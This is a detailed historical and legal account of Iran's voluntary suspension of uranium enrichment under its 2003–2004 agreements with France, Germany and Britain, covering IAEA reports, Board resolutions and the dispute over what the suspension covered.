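# Iran's voluntary suspension of uranium enrichment, 2003 to 2005

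## Uranium enrichment, the treaty and the demand that Iran stop

Between late 2003 and August 2005 Iran halted part of its nuclear programme under two agreements with France, Germany and the United Kingdom (later known as the E3), the first reached in Tehran in October 2003 and the second in Paris in November 2004. Both concerned uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for nuclear power stations and can also make the explosive core of a bomb. Iran made the first agreement in response to a demand from the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. The Board issued the demand in September 2003, after inspectors began to uncover nuclear work that Iran had hidden for years. Iran described the halt as voluntary and temporary, and the arrangement broke down when Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium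 for enrichment.

### From ore to centrifuge

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Many power reactors need fuel with a larger share, typically 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium generally contains more than 90 per cent. These figures come from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005), a collection of documents that the British government laid before Parliament.

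Before uranium can be enriched, a mill turns the ore into a concentrate known as yellowcake. A conversion plant then turns yellowcake into uranium dioxide, the dioxide into uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), and the UF4 into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently heated. Conversion does not enrich the uranium, but it produces the UF6 that the enrichment plant needs. Iran built its conversion plant at Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the UF6 was to go to Natanz, in central Iran, for enrichment up to 5 per cent. It would then return to Isfahan, where one plant would turn it back into uranium dioxide and another would make that into reactor fuel.

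Natanz uses gas centrifuges, narrow cylinders that spin UF6 at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next. The first full cascade at Natanz was to have 164 machines.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Of every 1,000 uranium atoms in natural ore, seven are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those seven would have to remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms to reach 5 per cent uranium-235, enough for reactor fuel, and only some 130 more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and effort is not exactly proportional to the atoms removed, but a plant that has made reactor fuel has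 already done most of the work towards weapons-grade material. To continue, its operator only has to pass the uranium through the same machines more times. Inspectors therefore cannot tell a civil centrifuge from a military one by looking at it, and have to check how much uranium goes in and what comes out.

A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be separated from it by reprocessing. Iran was planning a heavy water reactor at Arak, a type that runs on natural uranium and produces plutonium well suited to weapons. The demands on Iran therefore covered reprocessing too, though enrichment was always the main dispute.

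### What the treaty allows

The law starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which Iran ratified in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the research arm of the US Congress. Three articles in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text, bear on enrichment:

- Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.
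- Under Article III, the same states accept IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections, on all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to the research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful ends, so long as they respect Articles I and II. (Article I binds the states that already have weapons not to pass them on.)

Iran's Safeguards Agreement, which puts Article III into practice, entered into force on 15 May 1974. It obliges Iran to report its nuclear material, including imports and later processing, and to give the IAEA design information on its nuclear facilities. Until February 2003, the rules attached to the agreement required the design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Iran could therefore build an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the agreement, as long as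 it kept uranium out of the plant.

Ordinary safeguards focus on what a state has declared, so they are weak at detecting hidden sites. The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol to close that gap by giving its inspectors more information and wider access. Each state concludes its own protocol, and Iran had not signed one.

Article IV does not mention enrichment, and lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the omission. Iran reads the article's right to peaceful nuclear energy as covering the whole fuel cycle. The law scholar Dan Joyner defends this view in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013). He starts from the principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Since no rule prohibits enrichment, he argues, the right to it exists independently, subject only to the ban on weapons in Article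 II and the duty to accept safeguards in Article III. The American government once held something close to this view. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton quotes Senate testimony by William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency when the treaty was negotiated. Foster said that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II so long as it was under safeguards. Acton adds that one paragraph of testimony hardly settles the law.

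On the rival reading, the right depends on a state's conduct. Perkovich (2006), in *Defining Iran's Nuclear Rights*, points out that the treaty neither explicitly grants a right to enrichment technology nor specifically bans it, and that every right under it is subject to Article II. On this view, Iran had lost full use of its rights, at least for a time, because it had broken its safeguards obligations and the IAEA could not confirm that its programme was peaceful. Perkovich called this a problem of enforcement, not of rights. Some American officials go further. Ford (2009), in *Obama’s chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights*, holds that the right is to nuclear energy itself, not to whatever technology a state wants.

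Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. The IAEA had established that Iran breached its Safeguards Agreement, which falls under Article III. It had not established that Iran was making weapons, which is the subject of Article II. Because Article IV mentions only Articles I and II, a defender of Iran can argue that its Article IV right was intact. Perkovich replies that a state that hid its work has to lift the suspicion before it can claim the benefit of the doubt. Foster's formula would cover enrichment at Natanz under inspection, but not the centrifuge tests that Iran had run in secret.

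The E3 could seek a suspension without proving that the treaty banned enrichment. In the preface to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's collection, the British Foreign Secretary accepted that the treaty did not specifically prohibit enrichment and permitted it for exclusively peaceful purposes. He asked Iran to suspend it to build confidence, because of Iran's record. A voluntary suspension let Iran stop without giving up its reading of Article IV. The dispute continues, and in May 2026 a US representative told the treaty's review conference that there was no "inalienable right" to enrich, according to an article carried by Energy Central.

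### What Iran had hidden

In August 2002, press reports drawing on claims by an exiled Iranian opposition group described a large underground nuclear site at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, raised the sites the next month with Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. They agreed on an October visit, but it did not take place until 21 February 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time: a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000.

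Iran also admitted during the visit that it had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, after the supplier state had confirmed the transfer to the IAEA. The shipment included 1,000 kg of UF6, the material that centrifuges process. Iran argued that the amount fell below the reporting threshold. The IAEA answered that the threshold applied only to advance notice of an import, and that Iran had to report the material itself whatever the quantity. In June 2003 ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. He said that the quantities were not large but that the number of failures was a matter of concern.

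Iran's efforts at concealment in 2003 did more damage to its credibility than the old imports. Iran claimed to have developed working centrifuges without ever testing them with uranium, and inspectors wanted to know how. They focused on a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran said it had only made components. The IAEA's 2004 report lists the steps that Iran took between February and October 2003 to conceal the origin and extent of the programme. Iran denied inspectors access to the workshop in February and refused to let them take environmental samples in March. It dismantled equipment there and moved it to another company's premises. It also renovated part of the building so that sampling would not detect the use of nuclear material, and submitted incorrect and incomplete declarations.

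In March 2003 inspectors noticed that a cylinder of imported UF6 weighed less than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said that 1.9 kg had leaked through faulty valves, and later added that the cylinders had been stored where summer temperatures reached 55°C. In October they admitted that they had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye. By then the IAEA's centrifuge experts had judged that nobody could reach the level of technology at Natanz using only open literature and computer simulation, and inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from both sites. Iran said the particles came from contaminated components it had bought abroad.

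In a letter of 21 October 2003, Iran acknowledged the centrifuge tests, a laser enrichment programme that it had previously denied, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium between 1988 and 1992. ElBaradei reported on 10 November that the centrifuge programme dated back 18 years and that Iran had continued its policy of concealment until the previous month. He reported no evidence to date that the undeclared work was related to a nuclear weapons programme, but said that the IAEA would need some time before it could conclude that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. Each side later tended to quote only one half of that assessment.

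### The Board's requests

The Board has 35 member states and normally decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. Its first request to Iran, on 19 June 2003, was mild and made without a vote. In a statement summing up the discussion, the chairwoman said the Board "encouraged" Iran not to introduce nuclear material at the pilot plant until the open questions were resolved. She described this as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step to reassure others rather than a legal duty. The Board also urged Iran to conclude an Additional Protocol promptly and unconditionally.

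Six days later, on 25 June, Iran fed UF6 into the first centrifuge at Natanz. On 19 August it began testing a small cascade of ten machines. IAEA safeguards were in place for both, so neither step broke the Safeguards Agreement, but Iran had disregarded the Board.

The Board replied on 12 September with a resolution calling on Iran to suspend any reprocessing and all further enrichment-related activities, including the introduction of more nuclear material at Natanz. The suspension was to last until ElBaradei could give member states the assurances they required and Iran was satisfactorily applying the Additional Protocol. The resolution did not define "enrichment-related", which caused a long dispute in 2004.

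In the resolution, the Board decided that Iran must remedy its failures and cooperate fully with inspectors by the end of October 2003. Iran had to declare all imported enrichment components, allow unrestricted access and environmental sampling, provide complete information on its conversion experiments, and answer whether it had tested centrifuges with gas. The deadline did not apply to the suspension of enrichment, which the Board only "called on" Iran to carry out. The same resolution recognised the inalienable right of all member states to develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

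### Referral, and who wanted it

Iran took the deadline seriously because missing it could lead to referral to the UN Security Council. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board "shall report" any non-compliance it finds to the Council. On its own, the Board can do little beyond cutting off technical assistance and recommending that a state lose its membership privileges. The Council can issue binding orders and enforce them with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. Referral could have made the requested suspension a legal obligation, and would have moved the case to a body where the United States has a permanent seat and a veto. The Board did refer Iran in February 2006, and within months the Council demanded suspension.

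Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, explains that the Board decides on referral case by case, although the Statute makes it look automatic, and that safeguards agreements oblige the Board to give a state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. In 2003 the administration of George W. Bush pressed the IAEA to use the term "non-compliance" in order to trigger referral, while the E3 preferred to avoid it during their talks with Iran. ElBaradei took legal advice and learned that he had discretion over the term. His November report instead used the word "breaches" to describe Iran's failures to meet its obligation to comply. His lawyers regarded the two terms as equivalent, and the Board followed him.

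Washington had said in September that the deadline was Iran's "last chance", but Kerr (2003), in *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal to Restrict Iran's Nuclear*, also quotes a State Department official who conceded that the United States would face an "uphill battle" in persuading the Board to refer the case. American forces had invaded Iraq that March, and the International Crisis Group's *Dealing With Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2003) reported that powerful circles in Iran feared the United States meant to change their regime by force too. According to Perkovich, European governments worried that American leadership on Iran would repeat the Iraq experience. They could also offer Iran progress on a trade agreement, which the European Union was negotiating and had made partly conditional on the nuclear question.

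Iran put Hassan Rouhani in charge of the nuclear negotiations. Rouhani, a cleric, was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and became president a decade later. His negotiators included the diplomats Hossein Mousavian, Sirus Naseri and Mohammad Javad Zarif. On 16 October Rouhani told ElBaradei in Tehran that Iran would fully disclose its past and present nuclear activities during the following week and was ready to conclude an Additional Protocol. Five days later the foreign ministers of Britain, Germany and France (Jack Straw, Joschka Fischer and Dominique de Villepin) were in Tehran to settle the remaining issues, including the suspension.

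## The Tehran statement of October 2003

When Straw, Fischer and de Villepin reached Tehran on 21 October, their officials and Rouhani's had still not agreed on a text. Contacts had begun in early August, when the three ministers wrote jointly to Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi. Rouhani (2005) recalled in a speech to an Iranian audience, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, that the letter asked Iran to abandon its fuel cycle programme. According to Mousavian, in a newspaper interview republished by the Iranian news agency Shana (2003), the Europeans offered in later talks to supply reactor fuel and help build a power plant if Iran stopped enriching for good. Iran replied that a permanent halt was contrary to the NPT, and the ministers settled for a suspension.

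Iran's leaders had disagreed about whether to invite the ministers. Some thought that Europe could do nothing against American wishes, and the Foreign Ministry doubted that three such senior visitors would come. The ministers accepted, but first sent their ministries' directors general, who failed to resolve the differences. Rouhani and the ministers then negotiated from morning until about three in the afternoon. DW's *Iran Agrees to Inspections after EU Talks* (2003) quotes Fischer warning earlier that day that without an agreement "we have a very serious problem".

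The Board had demanded a full account of Iran's past nuclear work. Rouhani's difficulty was that the admissions in it could send the case to the Security Council, but withholding it would defy the Board and could have the same result. An official in Washington also expected a referral, telling Kerr that a complete declaration would probably contain "incriminating information" and oblige the Board to refer Iran. Rouhani therefore asked the ministers whether they would resist American pressure for referral, and says that they promised to.

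The statement does not include that promise, but Rouhani is not the only source for it. An American official said in November that several countries, including Germany, had assured Iran that the IAEA would handle the matter by itself, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*.

Rouhani and Mousavian both said that Iran had chosen its concessions beforehand and would have announced them without the Europeans. Both were defending a contested deal at home and had reason to deny that foreigners had imposed it. Their claim is credible for the Additional Protocol, since Rouhani had told ElBaradei five days earlier that Iran was ready to conclude one. It has less support for the suspension, where Mousavian could cite only a remark by President Mohammad Khatami, three days before the visit, that Iran might suspend enrichment conditionally.

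### The text

The UK Parliament's *Tehran Declaration* (2003) reproduces the joint statement in full. Paragraph 1 is a short preamble, paragraph 2 contains Iran's decisions, and paragraph 3 contains the European response. Each side "informed" the other of its position, and neither used "shall" or "undertakes", the usual language of a binding agreement.

In paragraph 2, Iran reaffirmed that nuclear weapons had no place in its defence doctrine. It said it had decided to cooperate fully with the IAEA and to correct "any possible failures and deficiencies". The word "possible" let Iran avoid admitting any failures in the joint statement, although it admitted a good deal in its letter to the IAEA of the same date. Iran also said it would sign the Additional Protocol, begin ratification procedures, and act in accordance with the Protocol in the meantime. It gave no date for ratification, which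 needed its parliament's approval.

Iran announced the suspension last, in a single sentence. It began with the words "While Iran has a right", meaning a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and then said it had "decided voluntarily" to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, "as defined by the IAEA". By stating the right first, Iran presented the suspension as a choice about how to use that right. It called the decision voluntary although the IAEA Board had called for the same suspension in September. Iran also left the scope to the IAEA, which had not yet defined enrichment activities for this purpose, and this omission caused most of the trouble in 2004.

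In paragraph 3 the E3 told Iran that:

- (a) they recognised its right to peaceful nuclear energy "in accordance with the NPT";
- (b) they saw nothing in the Additional Protocol that was meant to weaken a state's sovereignty, dignity or security;
- (c) in their view, full implementation of Iran's decisions, once ElBaradei had confirmed it, should enable the Board to resolve "the immediate situation";
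- (d) this would open the way to a dialogue on longer-term cooperation, and once international concerns, including their own, were fully resolved, Iran "could expect easier access" to up-to-date technology and supplies in several fields;
- (e) they would work with Iran on regional security, including a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Clause (a) does not mention enrichment. A European lawyer could read it as a restatement of Article IV, including its conditions, while Mousavian could tell Iranians that Europe had for the first time recognised all their rights under the treaty. In clause (b) the ministers answered the main Iranian objection to the Protocol, that it gave inspectors too much power. Clause (c) is the closest the text comes to the promise on referral, and the E3 hedged it heavily, partly because three governments could not commit the 35-member Board.

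### What the text left out

The statement set no start date for the suspension. The Mail & Guardian reported that Rouhani told the press conference it would run "from the date we will announce". On 27 October a government spokesman said that Iran had still not set a date, and the next day Kharrazi spoke of "technical" issues. The E3 could accept this because the Board's 31 October deadline did not cover the suspension, and they could announce a success ten days before the deadline. Iran gained time, and in October its engineers were finishing installing the 164-machine cascade at Natanz. Work at the site was continuing when inspectors visited on 31 October, but no UF6 was going into the cascade.

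The parties also did not specify how long the suspension would last. The E3 had begun by asking for a permanent end to enrichment and Iran had refused, so any figure would have reopened the argument. The ministers also left out the Board's September conditions for ending the suspension, so each side could believe that it would decide when to end it. For this reason, the International Crisis Group, writing six days after the visit, called the suspension the most fragile part of the deal. It wanted an indefinite halt or, failing that, an Iranian commitment to resume only under permanent international monitoring, and warned that leaving the question open could unravel the agreement.

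The statement referred to the IAEA's definition of enrichment activities instead of listing them. A list would have forced the negotiators to decide whether to include centrifuge manufacture and the conversion plant at Isfahan, and the meeting was already running into the afternoon. The reference to the IAEA also suited both sides politically. Iran could say that it was following a technical agency of which it was a member. The E3 could say that Iran had accepted the Board's demand, although the Board had asked Iran to suspend "enrichment-related" activities and the statement omitted the word "related".

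Clause (d) commits the E3 to no particular technology, quantity or date. It also lets the three governments judge whether Iran had met its conditions, since their own concerns are among those that Iran had to resolve. The statement does not mention the trade agreement that the European Union had put on hold over the nuclear dispute. The ministers thus avoided rewarding Iran for promises it had yet to keep, at a time when Washington disliked any deal with Tehran. Iran got less than it had sought, since it had earlier resisted signing the Protocol without an assurance of access to nuclear technology. But Rouhani most valued protection from referral, and he could see at the Board's next meeting, on 20 November, whether the Europeans delivered it.

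### What each side said at home

On the day of the statement, Rouhani told reporters that the suspension "could last for one day or one year, it depends on us". He said Iran would continue it as long as it was beneficial and end it "whenever we don't want it", according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. About 100 students protested against the ministers' visit. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported a rally of about 1,500 people against the Protocol and smaller demonstrations elsewhere, but considered them unlikely to change anything because Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had apparently approved.

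In the interview published on 6 November, the interviewer suggested to Mousavian that the Europeans had set the agenda and won. Mousavian replied that Iran had refused to stop permanently and had frustrated an American attempt to unite the world against it. He was also franker than Rouhani had been, saying that Iran's programme had aroused widespread mistrust and that without an agreement the Board would have sent the case to the Security Council, where Iran might have faced sanctions.

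Straw (2003) presented the same text to the British Parliament as a commitment by Iran to comply with the three key elements of the September resolution. He stressed that "the real test" would be early implementation, and that Iran could expect easier access to technology only once concerns were fully resolved. On BBC radio that morning he called the trip "successful as far as it went" and used it to argue for European cooperation. The Acronym Institute's *Visit to the Islamic Republic of Iran by the Foreign Ministers* (2003) includes the transcript and an article by de Villepin in *Le Figaro*. De Villepin wrote that Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment, but did not mention that Iran claimed the power to end the suspension at will, which Rouhani had said publicly two days earlier.

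Straw and de Villepin described what Iran had agreed to do, Rouhani described what it had not agreed to do, and the joint statement supported both accounts. The American reaction was cautious. Secretary of State Colin Powell called the statement "welcome" and said that Washington would wait to assess Iran's performance.

### The notice of 10 November

Iran gave a start date for the suspension on 10 November, the day of ElBaradei's report to the Board, when it informed him that it was suspending all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities with immediate effect. It said it would suspend all activities on the Natanz site, produce no feed material for enrichment, and import no enrichment-related items. In a separate letter, it accepted the text of the Additional Protocol and said it would act in accordance with the protocol until the protocol entered into force.

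The notice went further than the Tehran statement. It restored the words "enrichment-related", and its promise about feed material, as worded, covered the UF6 that Isfahan was to make. Iran expected to commission the first production line there that month, but that line would handle an earlier chemical step. Like the Tehran statement, the notice gave no end date.

On 12 November Iran shut down all the centrifuges in the cascade hall of the pilot plant. Operators removed the cylinder that fed gas to the machines, and inspectors sealed the points where gas entered and left, along with the traps that collect it. Cameras and other surveillance stayed in the hall. By the end of December inspectors had also sealed all the UF6 feed that Iran had declared, and they checked the equipment every month. As far as inspectors had seen, the plant had not yet run the full cascade of 164 machines with uranium.

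### The Board's November resolution and the split with Washington

ElBaradei's report gave the United States grounds for referring Iran to the UN Security Council, and American officials pressed the Board to find Iran in non-compliance. Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board on 21 November that Iran had acted "in full knowledge that its actions and omissions were violations". The State Department's case was partly legal and partly about precedent. An official had conceded in October that the Security Council need not punish Iran, but thought it important "to draw a line under Iran's noncompliance".

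Khatami said on 12 November that Iran's future cooperation depended on the outcome of the Board meeting, according to Dawn's *Iran has complaints over IAEA report* (2003). Iranian officials called a strongly worded resolution contrary to the Tehran statement and hinted at leaving the NPT, according to BASIC (2018), a British research group on nuclear arms. At the meeting, Iran implied that it might not conclude the Protocol, but it later relented.

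The E3 opposed referral and submitted their own draft, which the United States, Australia and Canada judged too weak. The E3's immediate reason was that Iran had disclosed its past work and stopped its centrifuges on the understanding that the IAEA would keep the case, and referral a few weeks later would have punished it for doing as the E3 had asked. Referral would also have put at risk the suspension and the wider inspections, which Iran could lawfully end because both were voluntary. De Villepin had already argued more broadly in his article that letting Iran continue illegal activities would end in confrontation and deadlock, and that the alternative was "a demanding dialogue".

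The three governments, which the Iraq war had divided, also did not want another crisis in the region, as both Rouhani and Mousavian observed. Straw and de Villepin each presented the Tehran visit as proof that Europeans could act together. The Americans saw that if Iran could avoid referral by confessing late, the penalty for hiding nuclear work would look small. The E3 in effect judged that the threat of referral would be more useful if they held it back, and the final text reflects that judgment.

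The Board adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 November, several days after most observers had expected a decision. It "strongly deplores" Iran's past breaches and expresses "the gravest concern" that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities, but does not contain the word "non-compliance". In return for that omission, the United States obtained what officials called a trigger mechanism. If "any further serious Iranian failures" came to light, the Board would have to meet immediately to consider all its options, but it would not have to refer Iran to the UN Security Council.

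The resolution also strengthened the suspension terms that the ministers had obtained in Tehran. The Board accepted Iran's term "voluntarily", asked Iran to maintain the suspension "in a complete and verifiable manner", and endorsed verification by IAEA inspectors, with a report due by mid-February 2004. Rouhani thought that the Europeans had kept their promise, and said that Russian diplomats had been amazed that Britain went against the United States. He may have given the Europeans too much credit, since the Americans had doubted from the start that they could win a referral.

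Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December. Its parliament had not ratified it by the following March, so inspectors' wider access, like the suspension, depended on Iran's consent. Inspectors had already used that access before Iran signed, during visits between 8 and 16 December, to examine two mass spectrometers at Karaj, near Tehran. These instruments measure how far uranium has been enriched. Iran had left both out of its October declaration, and acknowledged that they had been used in its laser enrichment programme.

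## What counted as enrichment: the dispute of 2004

The Tehran statement left the IAEA to define enrichment, and the IAEA tried to do so within weeks. On 5 December 2003 it sent Iran a plan for the suspension and asked Iran to confirm that it would follow the plan. The plan included halting production of feed material for enrichment, meaning the UF6 that Isfahan was to make. Iran's next statement on the subject, a diplomatic note of 29 December, gave its own list of commitments, which did not include this halt.

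The two sides argued over the list until the following autumn. Iran stated the scope of its suspension four times between November 2003 and June 2004, and the Board twice specified what it wanted Iran to add.

| Date | Source | Running and installing centrifuges | Assembling centrifuges | Making parts | Making UF6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2003 | Iran's notice | Stopped, with all activity at Natanz | Not named | Imports stopped, home production not named | Stopped |
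| 29 December 2003 | Iran's note | Stopped | Continuing, with IAEA supervision of storage | No new contracts | "There is no production" |
| 24 February 2004 | Iran's notice | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped "to the furthest extent possible" | Not mentioned |
| 18 June 2004 | Board's request | Stop | Stop | Stop entirely | Stop |
| 23 June 2004 | Iran's letter | Stopped | Resuming on 29 June | Resuming on 29 June | Outside the suspension, in Iran's view |
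| 18 September 2004 | Board's request | Stop | Stop | Stop, including imports | Stop, including tests |

### The December note and the Brussels understanding

In the December note, Iran promised to stop running or testing centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant, with or without uranium in them. It also promised to feed no more uranium into any centrifuge and to install no more machines in either Natanz plant. It added that it had no other centrifuge plant and no plans to build one during the suspension, and that it had dismantled its laser enrichment equipment.

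The note placed much looser limits on manufacture. Iran said that it did not intend to sign new contracts for centrifuges or their parts, which left the existing contracts running. It also offered to let the IAEA supervise the storage of machines assembled during the suspension, so it evidently expected to keep assembling them. Workers assembled about 120 centrifuges between November and mid-January, in addition to some 800 assembled before the suspension, according to the IAEA's February report. The December list allowed this, but it was much harder to reconcile with the notice of 10 November, in which Iran had said that it was suspending "all" enrichment-related activities.

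Iran then weakened its own position. On 20 January its officials admitted to IAEA experts that they held drawings of the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge than the P-1 machines at Natanz. Iran had left the P-2 out of its October declaration, which was supposed to cover its whole programme. The officials first said they had been short of time, and later that they had thought only the Additional Protocol required them to report it. ElBaradei called the omission "a matter of serious concern". With the Board due to meet in March, Iran had good reason to offer the Europeans something more.

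The E3 and Iran reached a second understanding in Brussels in February 2004. Iran told the IAEA on 24 February that it had agreed to suspend the assembly and testing of centrifuges. It would also suspend the manufacture of parts in Iran, including under existing contracts, "to the furthest extent possible", and would store under IAEA seal any parts from contracts it could not stop. It confirmed that the suspension applied to all facilities in the country.

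The IAEA's *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005) reproduces a note in which Iran later quoted the European side of the bargain. The E3 promised to "work actively to gain recognition at the June 2004 Board" of Iran's efforts. After that, the Board would act on reports that ElBaradei made when he saw a need, as in ordinary safeguards cases. This mattered a good deal to Tehran because ElBaradei had by then written four reports on Iran in under nine months, and each gave Washington a new chance to press for referral.

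Both sides had qualified their commitments. Iran could decide how far it was "possible" to stop its contractors, and the E3 had promised only to try.

### Nine workshops

At the March meeting, states disagreed about the February step. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, welcomed it but hoped that Iran would also stop making parts under existing contracts, according to the IAEA's *Excerpt from the Record of the 1094th Meeting* (2004). Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, called the suspension a voluntary gesture aimed at "prompt closure of the issue". On 13 March the Board adopted without a vote a resolution that called on Iran to extend the suspension to all enrichment-related activities throughout the country, and deplored Iran's silence about the P-2 centrifuge. Iran's delegate complained that a single country and a few associates had imposed the text. The Acronym Institute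 judged the outcome a defeat for Tehran, which had wanted the issue off the agenda, and a concession by Washington, because the Board postponed a fuller decision until June.

Iran was slow to carry out its February promise. On 12 March it postponed a round of inspections due to start the next day, citing the approaching Iranian New Year, and inspectors could not begin checking the halt in parts production until April. In the meantime workers went on assembling rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. Inspectors had counted 855 in February, and the total had reached 1,140 by April, when Iran said it would stop assembling them.

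On 12 April an official of Iran's atomic energy organisation told Reuters that the country had stopped making parts three days earlier and so had fulfilled its pledge, the Arms Control Association reported. But according to the IAEA's June report, inspectors confirmed that only three of the nine workshops Iran had declared had stopped. Another three, all private firms, continued production, saying that the atomic energy organisation had not compensated them adequately for the lost contracts. The last three belonged to the Defence Industries Organization, and Iran and the IAEA did not agree until late May on how inspectors would enter them.

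Iran itself had disclosed the trouble with its contractors in March, which counts in favour of its account. But the firms were asking for money, and a government determined to stop them could presumably have paid them.

The halt would have been hard to check even with Iran's full cooperation. A workshop that shapes metal cylinders handles no uranium, so inspectors have no nuclear material to weigh or sample. They could visit only the workshops Iran had named, and the IAEA acknowledged that it could give no assurance about parts made elsewhere. It settled for short-notice visits and advised against spending heavily on closer monitoring of the declared sites.

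In May, inspectors at Natanz inventoried the key centrifuge parts and sealed them in containers, along with 392 of the 402 assembled rotors. Iran asked them to leave the other ten unsealed for research, arguing that its suspension did not cover research and development. Iran had not mentioned this exception in any of its earlier notes.

### Testing or production: the UF6 quarrel

On 15 March 2004 Iran began hot tests (trial runs with real uranium) to bring its conversion plant at Isfahan into operation, starting with the purification of yellowcake. Two weeks later it announced that it was about to make uranium dioxide and UF4. Neither can be fed into a centrifuge, which requires UF6, the next product in the process. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 1 June that inspectors had seen nothing at Isfahan inconsistent with the suspension.

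On 29 April Iran informed the IAEA that it would start hot tests of the UF6 line on 6 May, and a few days later it added that it regarded these as tests, not production. The IAEA replied on 7 May that the UF4 in stock would yield about 100 kg of UF6, and that a test with that much material would "technically amount to the production of feed material". Iran answered on 18 May that it "has not, at any time, made any undertaking not to produce feed material", according to the IAEA's November report. It said its voluntary suspension had a "clearly defined scope" that did not include UF6.

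The words "at any time" are hard to reconcile with Iran's notice of 10 November, in which, as ElBaradei reported to the Board, Iran had decided "not to produce feed material for enrichment processes". In its December note, however, Iran wrote: "There is no production of feed material for enrichment processes in Iran." In the surrounding sentences, Iran stated what it would suspend, or did not intend to do, while the suspension lasted. This sentence described only the situation on 29 December and did not commit Iran to anything the following May. It was accurate, because the UF6 line at Isfahan was not yet ready to run. It is not known whether an Iranian official chose the present tense with the hot tests in mind, but the wording left a loophole that Iran used.

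Iran's best argument was therefore that the December note had replaced the November notice. ElBaradei's February report gave this some support, since he wrote that inspectors were verifying the activities specified in the December note. But in the same report he listed the production of all feed material among the activities Iran had suspended, and said that inspectors were monitoring Isfahan to confirm that it made no UF6. The IAEA could also cite the Tehran statement, in which Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment as the IAEA defined it. The plan of 5 December provided such a definition, which covered feed material.

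In its 2005 note Iran went further and claimed that IAEA staff had originally excluded the conversion plant from any definition of "enrichment-related activities". The December plan counts against this, but the claim may be partly true if the staff meant the plant's earlier chemical steps, which the IAEA did not object to in the spring of 2004.

The distinction between testing and production was weaker, because testing a UF6 line means making UF6. The question was how much a test needed. The test planned at Isfahan would have produced about fifty times as much UF6 as Iran had used in its secret centrifuge tests. Iran went ahead with the test at a smaller output, and by June the plant had made 40 to 45 kg.

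### The June resolution and Iran's reversal

ElBaradei told the Board on 1 June that Iran's decision to make UF6 was "at variance with" the IAEA's understanding of the suspension. France, Germany and Britain led the drafting of the resolution that followed. Kerr reported in *Global Nuclear Agency Rebukes Iran* that Washington wanted a deadline for Iran's full cooperation and a mechanism to trigger Board action if Iran failed to meet its commitments, but the Europeans refused both.

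The Board adopted the text on 18 June. In it, the Board acknowledged that inspectors had reached every location they had asked for, and welcomed Iran's declarations under the Additional Protocol. It deplored that Iran's cooperation had not been "as full, timely and proactive as it should have been", citing mainly the postponed March inspections. It called on Iran to resolve the difference over what the suspension covered by making no UF6 or centrifuge parts. As further confidence-building measures, it asked Iran to reconsider the testing at Isfahan and its plan to build a heavy water reactor.

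Five days later Iran told ElBaradei in a letter that it planned to "suspend implementation of the expanded voluntary measures" of February. From 29 June it would resume making centrifuge parts and assembling and testing centrifuges, "under IAEA supervision". Iran was withdrawing the measures added in Brussels but keeping the core of the December list. The cascade at Natanz stayed off and its stock of UF6 under seal.

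ElBaradei replied on 25 June that he hoped Iran would maintain its suspension. The IAEA's September report records that on 29 June he received a list of the seals Iran wanted to remove, and that the IAEA agreed the same day that Iranian operators could remove them without an inspector present. The seals were there only because Iran had volunteered to stop the work, so the IAEA had little ground for refusing. When inspectors came in July, Iran handed back 40 seals taken from Natanz and from two companies that worked on centrifuges.

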